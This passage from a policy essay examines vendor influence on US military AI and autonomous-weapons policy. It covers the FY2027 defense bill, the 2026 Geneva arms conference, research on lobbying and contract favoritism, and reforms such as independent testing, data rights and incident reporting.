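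Suppose two countries must each choose whether to build autonomous weapons, with outcomes scored from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each gets 3 if both abstain and 2 if both build. Building is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, because it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival abstains and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. So both countries build and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 by abstaining.

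With these scores, the vendors are right that America shouldn't give up the weapons alone, but an agreement that both sides kept would be worth having. Someone who thinks the weapons deter wars could reasonably give a higher score to the outcome where both sides build them, and then an agreement would have little appeal.

The main question is whether each side could trust the other to keep an agreement. The commission had a strong point, because a software update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret program to develop them. But governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without inspections, and armies have largely avoided them. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.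 That was only a statement, but it shows that China will sometimes accept a limit in principle.

Even if no treaty is possible, rivalry with China doesn't justify skipping tests, because an army gains nothing by being the first to field a drone that attacks its own side.

### From Senate bills to the defense law

Congress took up the issue in the NDAA for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Democratic senators introduced several bills around the start of June. Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting. Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each had a proposal, and Mark Kelly worked on another with a House member. Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced the most important bill on June 8. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted its language into the base text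 of the defense bill, which the committee finished drafting on June 10.

The draft would write the 2023 review process into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by revising a directive. It would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon had never done clearly. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. Such records might have answered some questions about Minab. A repository would collect reports of failures and near misses, such as a drone boat almost hitting another vessel.

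The committee would prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would restore part of the 2024 framework on a firmer basis. It left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, and the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. The committee also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, far from the prohibition that Anthropic wanted. DOT&E, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would be responsible for testing.

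A provision in the House's version would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI used in planning and "target development", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such software influences the use of force without firing weapons. The provision is more relevant to Maven than the rules for autonomous weapons are, though guidelines are weaker than a required review.

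It is still uncertain how much of this will end up in the final law. The public record doesn't show which companies supported or opposed these provisions. The Arms Control Association traces the Senate text to the senators' bills and doesn't mention any company's position. Companies may well have lobbied on the text, but disclosure forms that require them to name the issues they lobbied on don't require them to say which side they took.

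Both chambers also proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders want it to begin operating by October 2027. The leaders wrote on November 30 that the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. The command would give drone makers a powerful customer, and its mission includes "integrating the Joint Force and industry".

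### The UN conference of November 2026

The founders' 2017 letter was sent to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. They met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, and failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it would be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

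The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. Russia seems to have done most of the visible blocking, but both governments opposed a binding mandate.

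Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The Red Cross regretted the outcome, while the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended it as a significant step forward. His view has some merit, because after more than ten years of discussion the experts now have to produce a written text. But any member can still veto the result in 2028.

### Vendors and governments

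The American position is older than the companies that now defend it most loudly. A Pentagon working group under Paul Scharre drafted the original directive (Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*) three years before Shield AI was founded and five years before Anduril was. The Biden administration also opposed a binding treaty and proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021. The government had its own reasons for this position, because commanders have to deal with jammed drones and fast missiles regardless of which companies sell the solutions.

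Russia resisted negotiations at least as hard as the United States did, even though Anduril and Shield AI have no influence in Moscow. Military interest can evidently produce this position without help from American startups. But Russia also has an arms industry, and the comparison doesn't show that vendors have no effect in Washington.

The White House now makes both of the vendors' main arguments. In its June order, it promised AI for "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" and accused competitors of using AI weapons with little regard for human oversight. The order doesn't show whether officials took these arguments from the companies or the 2021 commission, or reached the same view themselves.

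Vendors have a better chance of influencing the details, such as the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. That exemption was added after 2012 and helps companies that sell armed drone boats, but it also has an obvious military purpose, and there is no public evidence that a company asked for it. The Pentagon must now review the directive every year, which gives companies a regular chance to argue for narrower definitions or wider exemptions. If the Pentagon published the comments it received, outsiders could compare them with the new text.

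## What the cases share and which counterweights worked

Contractors argued in public in all seven cases, but in most of them officials were already moving toward the position the contractors argued for. The table applies the five questions to one claim from each case.

| Case | Claim | Speaker's stake | Decision | Likely anyway? | Who could check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | The CIA is missing most Soviet missile tests | Atlas orders before a better missile arrived | More missiles, including two more Atlas squadrons than planned | Yes | The CIA, with spy planes and satellites |
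| Patriot | It intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds | Sales and reputation for Raytheon and the Army | None that anyone has traced to the claim | Production had already sped up | GAO, in 1992, with poor data |
| Anduril's tests | Failures are a normal part of making good weapons | Contracts and a $60 billion valuation | The military kept buying | Unknown | Military testers |
| Faster buying | Slow buying puts America at risk from China | Earlier and easier contracts | New default methods for buying software | Mostly, though perhaps not the details | Auditors for the delays, nobody for the forecast |
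| Maven | It makes targeting faster and more precise | A contract ceiling above $1 billion | A permanent place in the budget | Probably | The Pentagon |
| Anthropic | Claude isn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons | Its reputation, against possible losses of billions | The Pentagon dropped Claude | No | Anthropic, and the Pentagon if it runs tests |
| Autonomous weapons | They can spare civilians, and rivals will build them anyway | A market without a treaty | Reviews but no ban, and no treaty talks | Probably | Military testers, one weapon at a time |

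Counting these cases can't show how often vendors get their way, because the cases aren't a random sample. Most are famous because something went wrong or two powerful sides clashed, and people rarely document advocacy that officials ignored.

Almost every case involves a feared rival, except Patriot, where Iraq was already firing. Important data was always secret or missing, and the sellers knew things the buyers needed to know. Convair's engineers were right that a missile needs many test flights, though Lanphier drew the wrong conclusion from this. Critics overstate how often vendors cited urgency as a reason not to test. Hegseth listed testing among the obstacles to adopting AI, while the main texts of the industry campaign hardly mentioned it and Anthropic asked for more caution.

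Government officials made some of the boldest claims themselves. Intelligence analysts forecast 500 Soviet missiles, and a president announced the 41 interceptions. Companies led most clearly in the campaign for faster buying, but senators and Pentagon advisers were working on the same ideas.

The claims also differ in whether anyone could prove them wrong. Photographs could show how many missiles the Soviets had, and a log might show whether Maven proposed the school in Minab as a target. But nobody can know whether slow procurement would lead to defeat in a war over Taiwan unless the war happens, so a company can repeat that kind of claim for decades without anyone refuting it.

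People died in two of the cases: 28 soldiers and three airmen in the Patriot failures, and about 120 children at Minab. Wrong information in a computer system contributed each time. Nobody has shown that a vendor's public claims caused any of these deaths.

### Does venture capital set the pace?

In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, Schwarz (2025) argues that investors are remaking the military to suit how they make money. A venture capital fund usually has about ten years to multiply its investors' money, and most of its startups fail or do moderately well. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns. At that rate, if a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 startups and wants to triple its money, the best six have to return $180 million, or 30 times what the fund put into them.

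Selling a defense startup to a prime contractor has rarely paid anything like that, so the startup has to grow large enough to go public. It also has to grow quickly, because it needs new funding every 12 to 18 months and investors expect a higher valuation each time. Most Pentagon contracts took 18 to 24 months to finalize, so a startup could easily reach its next funding round without a signed contract.

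According to Schwarz, investors set out to change the Pentagon, their customer, through lobbying, lawsuits and stories about the next war. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 over launch contracts awarded without competition, and dropped the suit when the Air Force opened the bidding. Schwarz also sees the investors' language in what the Pentagon writes and says. A 2022 Pentagon guide to prototyping recommended that programs "fail fast, fail cheap". Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, told an Andreessen Horowitz event that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", as long as nobody broke the law or violated the Constitution.

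Schwarz's account of the money is convincing and explains why founders care so much about the date on a contract. The claim about military culture is harder to establish. Officials often borrow phrases from their hosts, and the Air Force was already producing the Atlas missile while testing it in the 1950s, without venture capital. Comparing armed forces that buy from few venture-backed companies would be useful. If they are rushing too, the war in Ukraine or fear of a rival is probably a better explanation.

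### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

In the nuclear industry, engineers estimate how likely an accident is, while regulators and elected officials decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this division of labor to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk people already accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now both estimate the risk of their own products and decide whether it is acceptable.

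They say the companies have done this partly by redefining terms. In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. AI laboratories use the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, without saying how likely failure is. They also rely on general benchmarks, but a high score on puzzles doesn't show that a model can pick targets, just as no single test could certify every kind of aircraft.

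Older industries set numerical grades. The lowest grade that Khlaaf and Myers West list allows a safety system to fail on 1 to 10 percent of the occasions when someone needs it, and the highest allows at most 0.01 percent. Thirty trials without a failure would only just support the lowest grade, by the same calculation as for Anduril's drones. The highest would take about 30,000. (The grades are for devices such as emergency shutoffs, so the comparison with a whole weapon is loose.)

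The Pentagon's testing of language models provides some evidence for their view. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon hired Scale AI, a vendor of such models, to develop a framework for testing them.

But "co-option" fits poorly because it suggests that the companies took over a job someone else was doing, when the Pentagon had largely left it undone. Directive 3000.09 sets no number for acceptable risk, and the testing manual doesn't cover generative AI. The Anthropic dispute, which came after the paper, also fits the theory poorly, because the government dropped the company after it set a stricter limit than the government wanted.

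Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard, because software fails differently and less predictably than people do. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone. Still, an officer who can ask either an analyst or a program to identify a tank needs to know which is wrong more often.

### Do governments choose their advocates?

A simpler explanation is that governments want speed and promote people who agree. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains of "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and says the year's military operations exposed the problem. The people who set out to "hack the Pentagon", in a phrase Schwarz quotes, were running the Pentagon's own innovation unit at the time.

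The events of February 2026 come close to an experiment because Anthropic and OpenAI had similar products and expertise. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic, which insisted on its own limits, and within hours signed with OpenAI, which accepted "all lawful purposes." Other executives could see that advising the Pentagon to accept company limits could lose them contracts.

This view explains the general direction of policy better than the details. A government that wanted speed could have written its own AI laws, but Congress copied some of the text that Schmidt's commission drafted. Officials may also want speed partly because they have spent ten years hearing the argument for it. An official who already favors faster buying still needs contract terms and test methods from somewhere, so the other two explanations could also apply.

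### Lobbying, donations and contracts

Economists and political scientists have mostly studied a narrower question: whether connections and money help a company win government contracts.

Ağca and Igan (2015) studied the sudden rise in military spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which no lobbyist had planned. In their working paper, defense contracts nearly doubled in size for companies that lobbied or had politically connected boards, but grew by less than 10 percent for other companies. They found no similar effect in other federal agencies' contracts.

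The published version, *The Lion's Share*, is more cautious. It puts the advantage for companies that lobbied at about a third and says the data can't establish a cause. Companies that lobby may be better at selling to the government or at the work itself. But the advantage appeared mainly among companies with limited ability to help the Pentagon efficiently, and on contracts that received less scrutiny, which is the opposite of what we would expect if merit were the whole explanation.

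Close elections allow a stronger test. A company that gave money to a candidate who barely won is probably much like one whose candidate barely lost, so a later difference in their contracts is more likely to come from having backed the winner. *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) applies this method to government contracts in general. It finds that companies with influence won more and larger contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight, and later renegotiated the terms successfully. Easier access to contracts improved the companies' performance, but the lax terms made them less efficient.

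In *Agency independence, campaign contributions, and favouritism in US federal government contracting*, Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2022) scored contracts for signs of favoritism, using data on donations and published federal contracts from 2004 to 2015. Raising a company's donations from $10,000 to $5 million increased the score by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a contract from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. In the agencies least protected from politics, the same donations added another third of a standard deviation, which would move the contract to about the 72nd percentile. The effect was largest for companies that gave to the president's party.

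They also compared contracts just above and below the values at which a more senior official must sign off, and found that political appointees scrutinized donors less. Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis, in *Agency Design, Favoritism and Procurement in the United States*, likewise link favoritism to how politicized an agency is. These findings support giving testers legal protection, because donations seem to have less influence when the people making a decision are independent.

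The research is mixed. The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters, describes a study in which each additional $201,220 in donations was associated with 107 more contracts worth about $5.3 million, or about $26 in revenue for every dollar given. Those contracts average only about $50,000, so the result is weak evidence about purchases as large as a fighter jet. The study also found that past relationships mattered more than donations, and that defense contracting was no more politicized than other kinds, and possibly less.

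The evidence on votes in Congress is weaker. Public Citizen's *Military-Industrial Complex Clinches Nearly 450,000% Return on Investment* lists the defense industry's donations to members of the House Armed Services Committee who voted for more military spending. Mike Rogers, then the committee's top Republican, received $404,525. But companies would give to members who already agreed with them even if money never changed a vote. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, acknowledges that supporters of higher spending believe in it. The percentage in the title is a return on investment only if the donations changed votes.

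Money and connections seem to affect who gets a contract and how closely anyone monitors it. The effects are moderate, and the studies didn't measure how much testing a weapon gets. Repeating the work on military AI would be hard because the Pentagon buys so much of it through OT agreements, which don't appear in the usual public database of federal spending.

### The counterweights, ranked by their record

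The table ranks the checks on vendors' claims by how well they worked in the seven cases, with the best first.

| Counterweight | Own data? | Legal independence? | Can publish? | Power before fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Yes | Varies | Often not, because of secrecy | Only through officials who use it |
| Testing office (DOT&E) | Yes, by law | Partial, since the secretary controls its staff | Yes, to Congress | Reports before full production but can't cancel |
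| Auditors | Yes, from agencies' records | Strong for GAO | Yes, if unclassified | No |
| Congress | Mostly what others supply | Yes | Yes | Yes, through money and laws |
| The press | Leaks and documents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Courts | What the two sides file | Yes | Yes | Only if someone sues |
| Vendors who disagree | Yes, on their own products | No | Yes, at a price | Can refuse to sell |
| Vendors' employees | Some | No | Within limits | Can cause delay |

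Independent measurement comes first because it settled arguments. Satellite images ended the missile gap scare, and Israeli data recorders revealed Patriot's clock error during the Gulf War. But evidence helps only if the right people see it. Eisenhower had photographs that voters and most of Congress didn't know about, so the scare continued until after the 1960 election.

DOT&E is the only listed check with a legal right to see a weapon's test data before full production. It ranks below measurement because a defense secretary can halve its staff in a day, as Hegseth did.

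Auditors are usually right, but their findings usually come late. GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of Patriot's engagements, but by then the Gulf War had been over for more than a year. A late correction can still improve the next purchase, but GAO can't make the Pentagon follow its advice. Eight months after GAO gave its 2025 advice about testing, the Pentagon had acted on none of it.

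Congress is the most powerful counterweight on the list, but it seldom uses its power. It created DOT&E, and since 2025 it has required the Pentagon to report every waiver of the autonomous-weapons review to the defense committees, including the reasons for the waiver and how long it lasts. But the Pentagon has ignored Congress's deadline for a report on the cuts at DOT&E. According to Toh and Ayoub, cuts to Congress's research staff, including the closure of its Office of Technology Assessment, have left lawmakers dependent on industry for technical advice.

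Reporters, who had no data of their own, made the best use of what others had collected. Much of what the public knows about Anduril's failures and the Minab strike comes from their reporting, which often relied on government employees. Those employees deserve more credit than they get. Four sailors and an Army technology official put their worries about Anduril's software in writing while there was still time to fix it. They couldn't publish, and their superiors could have ignored them, but they had seen the product fail and didn't work for Anduril.

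Courts are independent and can force the government to show its evidence, as Judge Lin did for the claim that Anthropic might sabotage Claude. But the appeals court left the judgment of risk to the Pentagon, and neither court had to decide whether any weapon was safe. Toh and Ayoub note that courts almost never examine how the government fights its wars.

A vendor that disagrees with the Pentagon knows its own product very well, but the Pentagon can easily punish or replace it. The vendor's employees can quit or protest, but when protests by Google employees led the company to leave Project Maven, the project continued without it. Vendors and employees would both rank higher as counterweights if the Pentagon had only one possible supplier.

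### What the reforms would cost

Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to negotiate rights to vendors' data before it signs a contract, so that it can audit AI systems and keep monitoring them. Once troops depend on a product, its maker can set the price of that data or refuse to provide it. Early in the F-35 fighter program, the Pentagon left maintenance to Lockheed Martin, and it has had trouble controlling repairs and costs ever since.

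Companies reasonably regard their training data and code as trade secrets. Testers could address most of that concern by examining both on the vendor's own computers, under a confidentiality agreement. Some startups would probably still charge more or refuse the contract. That seems acceptable for software that proposes targets, though perhaps not for a scheduling tool.

The targeting logs that the Senate committee wants would have different drawbacks. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its log, and sending the data home by radio can reveal the drone's location. An enemy could also learn from the logs what the software looks for, so the military would have to keep most of them secret. Investigators could still use them, which is the main reason to have them.

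Toh and Ayoub would also expand DOT&E, have it test more AI programs and keep its annual unclassified reports public. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test centers and a central list of facilities that programs could use, which partly answers the usual objection that testing takes too long. If a program is losing time because it can't find a range, this would speed up its tests without weakening them.

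According to Toh and Ayoub, some industry leaders instead want the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software enough. This would save time, and an experienced company may well run better tests than an overworked official. But American aviation regulators gave Boeing a similar role, and experts believe this contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The proposal would also remove the independent evidence that officials need to tell which vendors are mature.

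More testing is of limited use without a standard for what counts as passing. The fiscal 2026 defense law required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that a draft of the fiscal 2027 law still lacked clear standards for testing and deploying advanced AI. Khlaaf and Myers West want public bodies, together with legislators, judges and civil society, to decide how many deaths and accidents society will tolerate. They admit that this could take years or decades. In the meantime, each program could write down its acceptable error rate before it sees the test results. This would take almost no effort and would have helped with the Army's headset.

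Requiring advisers to disclose their interests has the fewest drawbacks of these reforms, because it delays no weapon and reveals no military secret. Some experts would refuse to serve if they had to publish their investments, but the government could reduce this problem by asking only for holdings in defense and AI companies, in broad ranges. Under such a rule, members of Congress would have known about those holdings of Eric Schmidt's when they voted on his commission's text. They still wouldn't have known whether the advice was good, but they might have sought a second opinion.

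Toh and Ayoub also propose lowering the threshold for certified cost data from $10 million to $750,000. They respond to companies' complaints about the paperwork by arguing that contractors already track these costs and can bill the government for complying. The rule would mostly affect prices, so if Congress will impose only limited paperwork on small companies, it should ask for test results before cost data.

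An incident repository like the one in the Senate committee's draft would address a different gap, because one military service may never hear about a failure in another. A legal commentary on Mondaq says a proposed Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents could be a significant milestone if it becomes law. Companies may worry about publicity and lawsuits, and the military about showing enemies how to defeat its weapons. The military could keep the details secret and publish yearly totals along with hours of use. Without the hours, a program that reports 20 near misses looks worse than one that reports two, even if it flew 50 times as much. A program could also look worse simply because it reported more honestly. The industry doesn't always resist, though. Rival drone boat companies agreed to share safety lessons after their accident in June 2025.

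Most of this depends on the defense law for fiscal 2027. Just Security describes the military AI bills that five senators introduced in May and June 2026 as one of the first serious efforts in Congress to set safeguards. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October 15, the full House had passed its version of the defense law, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include robust limits.
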